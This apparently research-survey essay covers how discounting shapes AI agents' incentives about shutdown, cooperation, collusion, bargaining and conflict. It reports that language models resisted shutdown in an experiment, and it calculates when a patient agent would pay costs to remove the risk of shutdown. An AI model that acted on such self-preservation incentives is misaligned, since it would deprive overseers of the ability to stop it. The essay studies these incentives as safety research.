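The proof compares a utility stream with the same stream cut short by shutdown. If the agent prefers to continue, its patience means it likes the continuing stream even better with e less before the time of shutdown and ke more after it. By transitivity, it prefers this altered stream to shutdown, so it would sacrifice e at the earlier step to keep running. If the agent prefers shutdown, its patience means it likes the continuing stream even less with e more before the time of shutdown and le less after it. It therefore prefers shutdown to this altered stream, so it would forgo e to make the shutdown happen. If it is indifferent between continuing and shutdown, both conclusions follow.

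Thornley's example is an agent whose goal is to discover facts. To be useful, it should at least prefer finding no facts now and 101 at the next step to finding 50 now and none at the next step. Suppose it shuts down after the next step in both cases. The agent is indifferent between shutting down after a step with no discoveries and shutting down before it. It therefore also prefers finding no facts now and 101 at the next step to finding 50 now and shutting down before the next step. It would give up 50 facts now to avoid the earlier shutdown.

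A discounting agent needs only a δ above 0.495 to make this choice. At δ = 0.9, it would give up as many as 90 facts, while a total maximiser would give up 100. The difference grows with longer delays. To gain 100 extra facts ten steps later, an agent with δ = 0.9 would give up 34 now, one with δ = 0.99 would give up 90, and a total maximiser would give up 99.

Thornley concludes that patience makes an agent both more useful and harder to shut down. To carry out a plan, an agent must be willing to give up a little now for much more later, but that willingness may also lead it to accept present losses to influence its shutdown. The theorem establishes only what the agent would be willing to give up, not how often it will have the opportunity or whether it will want to prevent the shutdown or cause it.

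Thorstad replies that preferences can depend on what people have asked for. His dog would rather eat something unpleasant than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when someone asks it to. If people urgently want to stop the agent, that is also evidence that continuing may lead to something bad it hasn't foreseen, so an agent that cares about the result has a reason to stop.

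He objects to an earlier theorem of Thornley's, which assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has tried to influence the button. The objection also applies to the Third Theorem, because an agent that values respect for requests may not be indifferent between two streams with the same utilities and shutdown time. But if its utility already includes that respect, the theorem still applies, and the remaining question is how much weight the respect gets.

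Thornley doubts that anyone could currently be confident that they had trained an agent to have a strong and general enough aversion to interfering with shutdown. A patient agent might be willing to accept the loss of utility from acting against that aversion. Thorstad answers that failing to do everything people want is very different from ignoring an emphatic request and causing a catastrophe.

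Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that they were about to shut down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling them to allow shutdown reduced this to 0 and 2 per cent for two of them, but only to 72 per cent for the third, Grok 4. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models always complied when told how to shut down or why people wanted them to. Clear requests therefore make a large difference, at least in this task. Nobody measured the models' time preferences, so the results don't show whether patience played any part.

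### A risk of shutdown at every step

A steady risk of shutdown can make even a patient agent act impatiently. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) calculates how much the agent would give up to remove that risk.

The agent earns 1 unit per step, and at each step there is a probability p that people shut it down for good. If it accepts the risk, its expected discounted sum is

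1/(1 − δ(1−p))

It can instead spend one step removing the risk. It then earns nothing in that step, pays a cost C, and earns 1 unit at every later step, which is worth

δ/(1−δ) − C

For p = 1 per cent and δ = 0.99, accepting the risk is worth about 50.3 and removing it is worth 99 − C. The agent will therefore remove the risk if C is less than about 48.7 steps of reward. At δ = 0.95 the limit is about 2.2. At δ = 0.9, accepting the risk is worth 9.2 and removing it only 9 even if C is zero, so the agent would not give up even the one step of reward that removal takes.

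Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds. The last column of the table covers the case where it can fail and failure leads to immediate shutdown. It gives the chance of success at which the agent would be indifferent about trying if trying had no other downside.

| δ | Value with a 1% risk | Value after removing the risk for free | Highest cost it would pay | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
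| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9 | none | wouldn't try |
| 0.95 | 16.8 | 19 | 2.2 | 88% |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 99 | 48.7 | 51% |
| 0.999 | 91 | 999 | 908 | 9% |
| 1 (total maximiser) | 100 | no limit | any finite cost | any chance above zero |

The possibility of failure deters an impatient agent much more than a patient one. The last row assumes an endless future, but a total maximiser with a thousand steps left would need about a 10 per cent chance of success.

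Saklakov also uses work by Turner and colleagues to argue that nearly every agent whose goal ignores human interests would have an incentive to remove the risk. But the theorems in that work prove only that, under certain conditions, at least half of the rearranged goals favour one branch over another. The agent with δ = 0.9 is also an exception within Saklakov's own model.

In the model, C is extremely high for an agent that respects human control, because acting against people would itself be a large loss. How high C must be depends on how much the agent discounts the future. A single penalty of 50 units would deter the agent with δ = 0.99 but not the one with δ = 0.999. No single finite penalty would deter a total maximiser with an endless future, although a penalty repeated at every later step could. An agent might also give requests absolute priority over its other goals, as someone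 might refuse ever to break a promise, and then no amount of future reward would change its choice.

### Making an agent safe by making it impatient

These results suggest that a designer could make an agent safer by making it impatient. Thornley calls this approach promising and suggests giving an agent less reward in training for later achievements than for earlier ones. The forum post *Can time preferences make AI safe?* proposes a question-answering system whose utility drops to zero after a fixed time. Plans whose benefits come only after that time would be worthless to it.

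An agent with a deadline acts like a total maximiser with a short future, so the protection a deadline gives depends on how much time the agent has left. In Saklakov's model with a 1 per cent risk, such an agent would give up nothing to remove the risk when it has ten steps left, but up to about 35.6 units when it has a hundred.

Discounting does least to discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown when people are most likely to intervene. In Saklakov's model, removing a shutdown risk of p per step for free is worthwhile when δ is above 1/(1 + √p), which is about 0.91 for a risk of 1 per cent, 0.76 for 10 per cent and 0.59 for 50 per cent. An agent with δ = 0.9 therefore ignores a risk of 1 per cent, but would give up as much as 3.7 units to remove a risk of 10 per cent and 7.2 to remove one of 50 per cent. When people have decided to stop an agent, the risk it faces is high and immediate.

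An agent with δ of 0.5 or less would never remove the risk in this model, because it would lose at least as much utility by giving up a step as it could gain. If removing the risk didn't take a step, any agent that cared at all about the next step would benefit from removing it. An impatient agent might also still choose a harmful plan if the plan yielded utility soon, or yielded enough of it.

Whatever protection discounting offers, it also makes the agent less useful. An agent with δ = 0.9 will neglect nearly any project that takes 100 steps and gives no reward until the end. A designer could reward each stage of the project as the agent completes it, but would then need to know in advance which stages lead to a good result. The agent's effective horizon also depends on the length of a step. With δ = 0.99, the horizon is ten seconds for an agent that acts ten times a second and more than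 three months for one that acts once a day.

Thornley argues that an agent with any degree of patience will sometimes be willing to make sacrifices to influence its shutdown. The proposal therefore works only if people can ensure that interfering with shutdown always requires a greater sacrifice than the agent is willing to make. This condition is plausible for a simple agent with a narrow task and a short horizon. It is harder to guarantee for an agent that is more patient and has more to gain, and it also depends on the agent staying impatient.

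### Having no preference about how long to run

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes a different kind of agent, which has preferences only between lives of the same length. It prefers finding five facts in a ten-step life to finding four, and it can plan those ten steps without discounting the later ones. But it has no preference between a ten-step life and a twenty-step life, however many facts it finds in each. Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely the different lengths are. It then has no reason to give up anything to make one length more likely than another.

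This is different from being indifferent between the lengths. If an agent were indifferent between finding four facts in a short life and four in a long one, it would prefer finding five in the short life to finding four in the long one. Thornley shows that if an agent prefers more facts to fewer and can find from zero to five in either life, it can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short life with a long one. The proposed agent neither prefers one life to the other nor is indifferent between them in any of the 36 pairings. The Third Theorem assumes that, for any two options, an agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent, so it doesn't apply to this agent.

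Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents*, trained agents to behave in roughly this way. The agents collected coins on small grids and could press a button to make the game last longer. According to Thorstad, the trained agents chose almost at random between the short and long games, and collected nearly as many coins as possible in each.

Thorstad argues that this approach sacrifices too much performance, because a longer life often allows an agent to do more good. If the short game offers one coin and the long game a hundred, an ordinary agent plays the long game and collects a hundred. An agent that chooses between them at random collects 50.5 on average, and the loss grows as the long game offers more coins.

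An impatient agent neglects later rewards even when nobody wants to stop it, whereas Thornley's agent can plan patiently for as long as it runs. Thornley's agent loses out because it doesn't try to run for longer. Designers can reduce that loss by letting people decide how long the agent runs, but they would still have to make sure it doesn't neglect ordinary threats to its work, such as a flat battery.

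## Cooperation between agents that meet repeatedly

An agent that will meet the same partner again has to consider how the partner will respond to what it does now. It may give up an immediate gain so that the partner keeps cooperating, and the more it values later utility, the more it will give up.

Game theorists usually study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows one player's payoffs, with the standard letters and example numbers.

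| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the players meet only once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore get 1, although both could have had 3 by cooperating. Patience doesn't help, because there is no later round.

### The cooperation threshold

Now suppose that the game repeats with no known end, and that one player follows a strategy called Grim. It cooperates until the other player defects, and from then on it always defects. The other player can cooperate throughout and get R in every round, which is worth R/(1−δ). If it defects instead, it gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1−δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

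δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

For the payoffs in the table, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. At δ = 0.3, cooperating is worth 4.3 and defecting 5.4. A total maximiser with an endless future compares running totals. Defecting puts it ahead after one round, level after two and behind from the third round onwards, so it cooperates.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, give the same threshold in another form and point out that Grim is the strongest possible punishment. If δ is below the threshold, no threat can make both players cooperate in every round.

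Patient players can sustain cooperation with a milder threat than Grim, in which both players defect for a fixed number of rounds after any defection and then cooperate again. The threshold rises only to 0.51 with five rounds of punishment, and to 0.62 with two. With one round, a defector gains 2 now and loses 2 in the next round, so even a total maximiser would be indifferent between defecting and cooperating. A milder threat is useful if players sometimes defect by mistake, because under Grim one mistake ends cooperation for good.

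The continuation probability, the chance of another round, multiplies δ just as the chance of surviving a step does. An agent with a δ of 0.9 and a 50 per cent chance of meeting its partner again therefore has an effective δ of 0.45 and defects, while a total maximiser would have an effective δ of 0.5, exactly at the threshold. The argument also assumes that the worst a player can do is stop cooperating. If a player could eliminate its partner for good, patience might make fighting more attractive.

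### What patience makes possible

Patience makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each player expects the other always to defect, defecting is the best response at every discount factor δ, and also for an agent that maximises total utility. Mutual defection is therefore always an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

The folk theorem describes how many other equilibria there are. If some sequence of actions would give each player a higher average payoff than it can guarantee itself, then discounting players who are patient enough have an equilibrium that produces those payoffs, or payoffs as close to them as one likes. In the example, a player can guarantee itself 1 by always defecting.

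For players who maximise their long-run average payoff, every such pair is an equilibrium outcome without any condition on δ, and so are pairs that give a player exactly what it can guarantee for itself. These players can also carry out threats more easily, because punishing someone for a finite number of rounds doesn't lower their own average.

Some of these equilibria are very unequal. Suppose two players both cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds the first defects and the second still cooperates. If either departs from this pattern, both defect forever. The first player averages 4 per round and the second only 1.5, which is still more than the 1 per round the second would get if both always defected.

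The second player is most tempted to defect in odd rounds, when it could take 5 instead of 3. It resists if its δ is at least 0.843, while the first player needs a δ of only 0.366. Two agents with δ = 0.6 could therefore cooperate in every round but could not sustain this unequal pattern. Two agents with δ = 0.9 could sustain either, or defect forever. The first player can exploit a more patient second player because that player has more to lose from ending the relationship.

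### A known last round

The threat of retaliation stops working if both players know which round is the last. Nothing they do in that round can affect the future, so both defect. In the round before, each knows that the other will defect next time anyway, so neither has a reason to cooperate. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Even total maximisers defect in every round when they know which round is the last. In a game of ten rounds, each ends up with 10, although mutual cooperation would give each of them 30. They value the final round as highly as the first, but they have no later round in which to reward or punish what happens there. A discounting agent in an endless game can therefore cooperate where a total maximiser with a known deadline would not.

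The conclusion depends on the players being sure about each other. Suppose two rounds remain, and a total maximiser thinks its partner either follows Grim or always defects. If it cooperates first and then defects, it gets 8 from a Grim partner and 1 from a defector. If it defects in both rounds, it gets 6 from a Grim partner and 2 from a defector. It should therefore cooperate in the first round if the chance of a Grim partner is above one third. An agent with δ = 0.9 needs that chance to be above about 38 per cent to cooperate, and an agent with δ of 0.5 or less would never cooperate.

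### Experiments with people

Researchers cannot easily change how patient people are, but they can change the chance that a game continues. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, did this with 390 students. After each round, a student rolled a four-sided die to decide whether the game went on. The chance of continuing was 0, one half or three quarters, so games lasted one, two or four rounds on average. In other sessions, different students played games with a fixed length of one, two or four rounds. No two students met in more than one game.

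Once the students had played a few games, they cooperated in about 9 per cent of choices when there was no chance of another round, 27 per cent when the chance was one half, and 37 per cent when it was three quarters.

The fixed games show that the expected length of a game doesn't explain all of this difference. In the first round, 46 per cent of students cooperated when the continuation probability was three quarters, compared with 35 per cent when they knew the game would last four rounds. In the fourth round, the rates were 35 and 11 per cent. Students cooperated much less when they knew a round was the last, but they didn't all defect from the start, as the argument about a known last round predicts they would.

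Dal Bó also tested the threshold, using two versions of the game with slightly different payoffs. The formula above gives a threshold of 0.54 for the first version and 0.45 for the second. At a continuation probability of one half, both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds in the first version and 19 per cent in the second. At three quarters, which is above both thresholds, the rates were closer, at 21 and 26 per cent.

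Earlier experiments had found weaker effects, partly because each participant played only one repeated game with a given continuation probability. Dal Bó and Fréchette combined data from 15 later studies with 2,415 participants and estimated how experience changes behaviour. For one set of payoffs, raising the continuation probability from about 0.1 to about 0.9 increases cooperation in the opening round from 49 to 62 per cent in a participant's first repeated game, and from 20 to 81 per cent by the fifteenth.

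Even with experience, many people defect when cooperation could be an equilibrium. The threshold doesn't include S, the payoff for cooperating when the partner defects, but a player who is unsure about its partner has to consider it. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore also use a stricter condition, under which cooperating must be the better choice when the partner is equally likely to follow Grim or always defect. For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, this requires a δ of at least 0.6.

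The table shows how often people cooperated in the opening round of their first, seventh and fifteenth games. The last row is a subset of the one above it.

| Condition | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation probability below the threshold | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| At or above the threshold | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Also meets the stricter condition | 54% | 56% | 63% |

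When a game meets the first condition but not the second, people cooperate about as rarely as in a single-round game. In one experiment with a continuation probability of 0.75 and a threshold of 0.5, almost nobody cooperated. A player in that experiment who cooperated with a defector lost eight times what they would have gained from mutual cooperation. In an earlier experiment, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette also found that when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell to low levels as players gained experience.

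Patience reduces how much trust a player needs. For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a partner who either follows Grim or always defects, the lowest chance of a Grim partner at which cooperating is worthwhile is:

| δ | Chance needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% |
| 1 (total maximiser, endless future) | any chance above zero |

A player that cooperates with a defector loses 1 unit in the first round and can defect from then on. If the partner turns out to be cooperative, the player gains in every later round. A very patient agent should therefore be willing to cooperate at first, even with a partner it expects to defect.

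These experiments are better evidence about continuation probability than about time preference. Participants were paid for all rounds at the end of a session, so money earned in a later round reached them no later than money earned in an earlier one. In 1993, Robert Feinberg and Thomas Husted came closer to varying δ itself by shrinking the payoffs from one round to the next. People cooperated more when the payoffs shrank more slowly, but the effect was small and the payments were low.

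### Language models in a donation game

Cooperation can also develop between agents that never meet the same partner twice, if they learn how a partner has treated others. Zhu, Lin and colleagues studied this in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), using groups of nine language-model agents. In each round, one agent could give up 1 unit so that another agent received 5. The recipient then posted a public message about what the donor had done. Each agent alternated between the two roles, and no pair met more than once.

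Suppose every agent helps only those who have never refused to help someone. An agent that helps now loses 1 unit of utility and gains 5 the next time it plays, and this exchange then repeats. An agent that refuses gets nothing, now or later. Helping is therefore worthwhile if 5δ is at least 1, so the discount factor δ must be at least 0.2. In general, this threshold is the utility lost by helping divided by the utility gained from being helped. As in the prisoner's dilemma, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody ever helps.

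Zhu and colleagues told each agent its discount factor and instructed it to maximise its own discounted reward. They tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, with five runs for each setting. The table gives the share of rounds in which the donor helped.

| Model | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 36% | 69% |
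| Kimi-K2 | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The first two rows fit the theory closely, since agents almost never helped below the threshold and helped often above it. GPT-4o Mini helped nearly every time regardless of δ, even though helping at δ = 0.1 lowers an agent's own discounted reward. Some of the other differences may be due to chance, because results varied widely between runs.

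The first four models in the table, which Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, behaved as theory predicts when there was a known last round. When told that the game would end after 36 rounds, they helped at most 2 per cent of the time. GPT-4o Mini still helped 96 per cent of the time and LLaMA 4 Maverick 54 per cent. The games described as endless also stopped after 36 rounds, so the difference between the two versions came from what the models were told about the game's length.

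Without public messages, the four reasoning models never helped, even at δ = 0.99. An agent's patience gives it no reason to help a stranger if nobody else will find out. If others are watching, reputation can also give an agent a reason to treat weaker partners well.

The agents' instructions specified δ, so the experiment shows how well they could work out what a given level of patience implies, not how patient the models would be without being given a discount factor. The instructions also explained how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium, but leaving out this explanation at δ = 0.99 had no consistent effect on cooperation.

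### When both agents explore

More patience doesn't always make a pair of agents better off. In *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) modelled two animals looking for food along a line. Both start at a small source and don't know about a larger one at the far end. Each animal has a fixed exploration rate, the chance that it moves randomly instead of heading for the best source it has found. If both are at the same source, they share the food.

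The best arrangement is often for one animal to explore while the other stays. The near source then never goes unused, and the explorer has the far one to itself. Competition can prevent this division of labour in two ways:

- both stay, because neither would gain enough from the long search
- both explore, because each does better by searching than by staying while the other searches

A higher δ makes exploring worthwhile even when the far source is less rich, so it can get the pair out of the first situation. But if it makes both animals explore, it can lead them into the second. In one example, with an effective horizon of 5,000 steps, the pair's combined reward was 5,000 if both stayed, 11,082 if one explored and 9,357 if both did. When the animals adjusted their exploration rates in small steps, 83 per cent of starting points led to both exploring, even though each would have done better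 if only one had.

Patience cannot support cooperation through threats here, because each animal's exploration rate is fixed, so it cannot punish the other for exploring. In a second version of the model, an animal that reaches the far source sends a signal, and the other can then change its rate. In the same example, both animals now explore until one finds the far source and the other stays at the near one, which raises their combined reward to 11,362. Wolfe and Plotkin found that signals removed many of the cases in which both explored too much, but could not help when both stayed, because neither animal reached the far source to send a signal.

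They also considered food patches that run out, after which both animals start again in a new one. A constant chance of a patch running out has the same effect as a lower δ, as does a constant risk of being stopped. This effect can be good or bad for the pair.

### Sellers who keep prices high

Cooperation that benefits the partners can harm everyone else. Suppose several identical sellers share a market and agree to charge a high price. Any of them can undercut the rest slightly and take nearly all the profit for one period, but the others then start a price war in which nobody earns anything. With n sellers, each gives up a share of 1/n in every period if it undercuts, so the threshold is

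δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two sellers can keep the price high if their discount factor δ is at least 0.5, while ten sellers need a δ of at least 0.9. If the high price is 10 and the competitive price would be 6, each customer who still buys pays 4 more, so customers would be better off with impatient sellers.

In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and his colleagues showed that pricing algorithms can learn this behaviour by trial and error. Their simulated sellers learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they did not communicate and nobody had programmed them to collude. If one seller cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

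Since this kind of collusion relies on later punishment, making the sellers myopic should weaken it. But agents can also have a shared interest in high prices that doesn't depend on the future. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) describes two agents on opposite sides of a financial market, rather than two rival sellers. One agent chooses how strongly each trade moves the price, and the other chooses how much to buy or sell.

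Both agents hold some of the asset and value it at its current market price. If one holds 40 shares and the other 60, a price rise of 1 adds 40 to the first agent's wealth and 60 to the second's. Both therefore gain immediately when trades push the price up, so they don't need threats or promises to cooperate. In simulations, agents that gradually adjusted their strategies to increase this gain learned to push the price further and further above the level that outside events alone would have produced.

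Foscari and colleagues compared agents that maximise the expected increase in their wealth over the next step with agents that maximise the long-run growth rate of their wealth. Both had an incentive to push up the price, so making such agents short-sighted would not remove that incentive. It disappears when total holdings are zero, as in a prediction market where every bet on an outcome has a matching bet against it.

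The result shows that such an incentive can exist, but does not establish how large it is in real markets. The model leaves out many forces that would bring an inflated price down, such as other traders who notice it. It also assumes that agents value their holdings at the market price, whether or not they could sell everything at that price.

### Partners of unequal patience

If two agents have different discount factors, they will both cooperate in every round only if both factors meet the threshold. When the threshold is 0.5, a total maximiser cannot sustain cooperation with a partner whose δ is 0.4. The partner would take the 5 units now, even knowing it would get only 1 in every later round.

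The two could still cooperate part of the time. In the unequal pattern described earlier, the favoured player needs a δ of only 0.366, while the other, who gets less, needs 0.843. An agent with δ = 0.4 can therefore sustain this pattern with a partner whose δ is at least 0.843, provided the impatient agent is the one that defects in even rounds.

Differences in patience can also benefit both agents, because they can trade early payoffs for later ones, as the game theorists Ehud Lehrer and Ady Pauzner showed in 1999. Suppose two agents share a machine that produces 1 unit of utility per step, and one has δ = 0.95 and the other δ = 0.8. Both do better if the impatient agent takes everything for the first four steps and the patient agent takes everything after that than if they split each unit equally.

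| Agreement | Value to the agent with δ = 0.95 | Value to the agent with δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split at every step | 10 | 2.5 |
| Impatient agent first, patient agent later | 16.3 | 2.95 |

Both prefer the second agreement, because each gets more utility at the times it cares about most. Two agents with the same δ could not both gain from such a trade, since any change in timing that helped one would hurt the other equally.

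The agreement is hard to keep. After step four, the impatient agent has nothing more to gain, so it would stop cooperating if the machine needed its help. The patient agent must therefore keep giving it at least as much as it could get by leaving. Lehrer and Pauzner showed that, for this reason, partners cannot sustain some trades that would benefit them both, however patient they are. A binding contract would solve this problem.

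### Bargaining over a fixed prize

A patient agent has the advantage when two agents must agree on how to divide something. In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a model in which two agents take turns proposing how to divide a prize. They divide it once one accepts the other's proposal, and each rejection delays the next proposal by a step.

Each proposer offers just enough to make waiting pointless. Let x be the share that agent A keeps when it proposes, and y the share that agent B keeps when B proposes. If B refuses A's offer, it can get y one step later, which is worth δ_B·y now, so A must offer that much. B must likewise offer A a share of δ_A·x. This gives two equations:

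1 − x = δ_B·y and 1 − y = δ_A·x

Solving them gives the share that A gets if it makes the first proposal:

x = (1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_A·δ_B)

| First mover's δ | Partner's δ | First mover's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 83% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 51% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 56% |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 21% |
| 1 (total maximiser) | 0.8 | 100% |

Moving first helps a little, because a partner that refuses an offer has to wait a step, but patience matters much more. Against a partner with δ = 0.8, the agent with δ = 0.95 gets 83 per cent if it goes first and still gets 79 per cent if it goes second. The agents reach agreement immediately in every case in the table, so the patient agent gets its larger share without waiting, because both know that it could wait.

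A total maximiser gets the whole prize from any partner that discounts at all, because it loses nothing by refusing an offer, while each refusal makes the eventual prize worth less to its partner. This advantage shrinks if the negotiations might break down. If there is a 5 per cent chance that they end for good after each refusal, the total maximiser's share as first mover against the partner with δ = 0.8 falls to 86 per cent.

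These shares assume that each agent knows how patient the other is. Otherwise, an impatient agent would have reason to pretend it could wait, for example by refusing an offer, and the prize might lose value while the agents tested each other.

When both agents are total maximisers with an endless future, neither loses anything by waiting, so any division of the prize can be an equilibrium and the model no longer predicts a particular share. A known deadline would settle the division in favour of whoever makes the last proposal. That agent could demand everything in the final step, because the other would have no later chance to bargain.

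## Conflict between rivals whose fights have lasting effects

A player that defects in a repeated prisoner's dilemma faces an equally strong partner in the next round, and that partner can retaliate. Wars and lawsuits, however, often change the relative strength of the two sides, and a loser that drops out altogether cannot retaliate. If winning today weakens a rival tomorrow, patience can make fighting more attractive, because the gains from fighting come later than the losses.

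### One period or two

Suppose two equally strong rivals compete for a prize of 100 in each period. Each must spend 30 per period on arms while the other is a threat. They can divide the prize or fight over it. Fighting destroys 30 of that period's prize and eliminates the loser. The winner then takes the whole prize in every later period and no longer needs arms.

If there is only one period, both sides do better by settling. They have already paid for their arms, and a settlement leaves 100 to share while a war leaves 70. If there are two periods, a settlement leaves 100 now and 40 in the next period, after both sides have paid for arms again. A war leaves 70 now and 100 in the next period. The total is 140 with a settlement and 170 with a war, and each side has an even chance of winning, so two total maximisers would both rather fight.

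The economists Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas presented this contrast in *Conflict Without Misperception or Incomplete Information* (2000). In their model, settling is always better for the rivals over a single period, but war can be better over two because the victor keeps its advantage. They showed that two fully informed rivals could choose to fight, whereas economists had mostly explained wars by what each side doesn't know about the other.

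### When settlement is better

McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, extended the argument to a future with no known end. The figures above come from their work. Leaving out the first period's arms, which both sides pay for either way, the combined value to two sides with discount factor δ is

settlement: 100 + 40δ/(1−δ)

war: 70 + 100δ/(1−δ)

Settling saves 30 now but costs 60 in arms in every later period. It is at least as good as war when 30 ≥ 60δ/(1−δ), or in general when

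(1−δ) × loss from destruction ≥ δ × combined arming cost per period

In the example, settlement is better only if 30(1−δ) exceeds 60δ, which means δ must be below one third. The table shows each side's expected payoff, including the cost of its arms in the first period.

| δ | Settlement | War |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (myopic) | 20 | 5 |
| 1/3 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 455 |

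Above the crossover, peace leaves the two sides less to share than war would, so no payment between them can make both prefer peace. A total maximiser with an endless future would fight any war with finite losses, because the resources spent on staying armed would add up without limit.

The example fixes the cost of arms, but if rivals could choose how much to spend, patient ones would arm more heavily because they have more to gain from winning. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of total arms spending, each spends 17.5 at δ = 0, 30 at δ = 1/3 and 92.5 at δ = 0.75. The extra spending makes a long armed peace even less attractive to patient rivals.

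Winning can have lasting value even if it eliminates nobody. McBride and Skaperdas describe a defendant who faces a new lawsuit in every period and could fight one to discourage the rest. Suppose settling costs 10 each time, while going to court costs 40 on average and has a 60 per cent chance of ending the lawsuits. After a defeat, each later settlement costs 20. Going to court is worthwhile only if δ is above about 0.94, so a patient defendant would fight a case that an impatient one would settle.

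These calculations assume that utility is proportional to the amount a side receives. With strongly diminishing returns, even a total maximiser may prefer a secure share to a gamble for everything. If utility were the cube root of what a side keeps in each period, a settlement that leaves it with 20 would be worth 2.71, while an even chance of 100 would be worth 2.32.

### An experiment on settlement and conflict

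McBride and Skaperdas tested their prediction on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each match, two students chose between "split" and "flip", neutral names for settlement and conflict. If both chose to split, each earned 20 points in every round. If either chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner got 40 points in the first round and 100 in every later round, while the other student lost 30 points and then got nothing.

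The students knew the continuation probability, which was 0, 0.5 or 0.75. Theory predicts settlement when it is 0 and conflict at both higher values, which are above the crossover of one third.

| Continuation probability | Students who chose conflict | Pairs that ended in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 87% |
| 0.75 | 66% | 92% |

The share of students who chose to settle fell from 73 to 34 per cent over the three probabilities, whereas cooperation in Dal Bó's prisoner's dilemma rose over the same three. The small difference between the settlement shares at 0.5 and 0.75 could easily be due to chance.

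Individual behaviour varied more than the averages suggest. Only 39 of the 72 students followed the predicted pattern strictly, choosing conflict more often at each of the higher continuation probabilities than at 0. After the experiment, 52 students said they had become more likely to choose conflict as the probability rose, and explained why. Of these, 35 had followed the pattern strictly, compared with 4 of the other 20.

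The students in the experiment had no opportunity to build trust. Each made one choice per match, a settlement in the first round applied to all later rounds, and nobody could reduce the cost of arms. The results therefore show that people respond to the lasting benefits of winning, but do not show whether they would fight if they could negotiate disarmament.

### A rival that is growing stronger

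An agent may also fight because it expects to be weaker later. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested a model of such preventive wars that the political scientist James Fearon proposed in 1995. In every period, two sides divide a resource worth 1. The rising side proposes a division, and the declining side either accepts it or starts a war. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.2, and the winner keeps the resource from then on. The declining side has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war in the first period, but only a 30 per cent chance in any later period.

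Even if the rising side offers the whole resource in the first period, the declining side may fight, because the rising side can't credibly promise to stay generous once it is stronger. At a discount factor of δ = 0.7, war is worth 2.13 to the declining side, while accepting the whole resource now and smaller shares later is worth only 1.56, so it fights. At δ = 0.3, war is worth 0.80 and accepting is worth 1.07, so it accepts.

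In general, the declining side fights when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1−δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, and c is the declining side's cost of war. With these figures, the crossover is at δ = 0.5. As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches zero, so a sufficiently patient declining side fights over even a small permanent shift in power.

This result depends on a limit on how much the rising side can pay in each period. At δ = 0.7, the rising side could prevent the war by paying about 1.57 at once and still be better off than if it fought, but it has only 1 to offer in any period. If it could borrow against its future gains, the two sides could settle. Borrowing would not help in McBride and Skaperdas's model, where peace is expensive because both sides have to stay armed.

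Tingley assigned 36 students to a continuation probability of 0.3 and another 36 to one of 0.7. Each student played a series of matches with different partners, then a second series. In the second series, students rejected 51 per cent of first offers at the lower probability and 63 per cent at the higher one. A difference this large in the predicted direction would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. Across both series, the rates were 53 and 58 per cent, which is weaker evidence of an effect.

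The difference was clearer among generous offers. When the proposer offered at least 0.7 in the second series, students rejected 35 per cent of offers at the lower probability and 61 per cent at the higher one. In theory, at a probability of 0.3 the proposer offers 0.73 and the other side accepts. The average offer in the second series was only 0.63, which may explain some of the rejections. The experiment supports the predicted direction of the effect, but many students did not behave as the model predicts.

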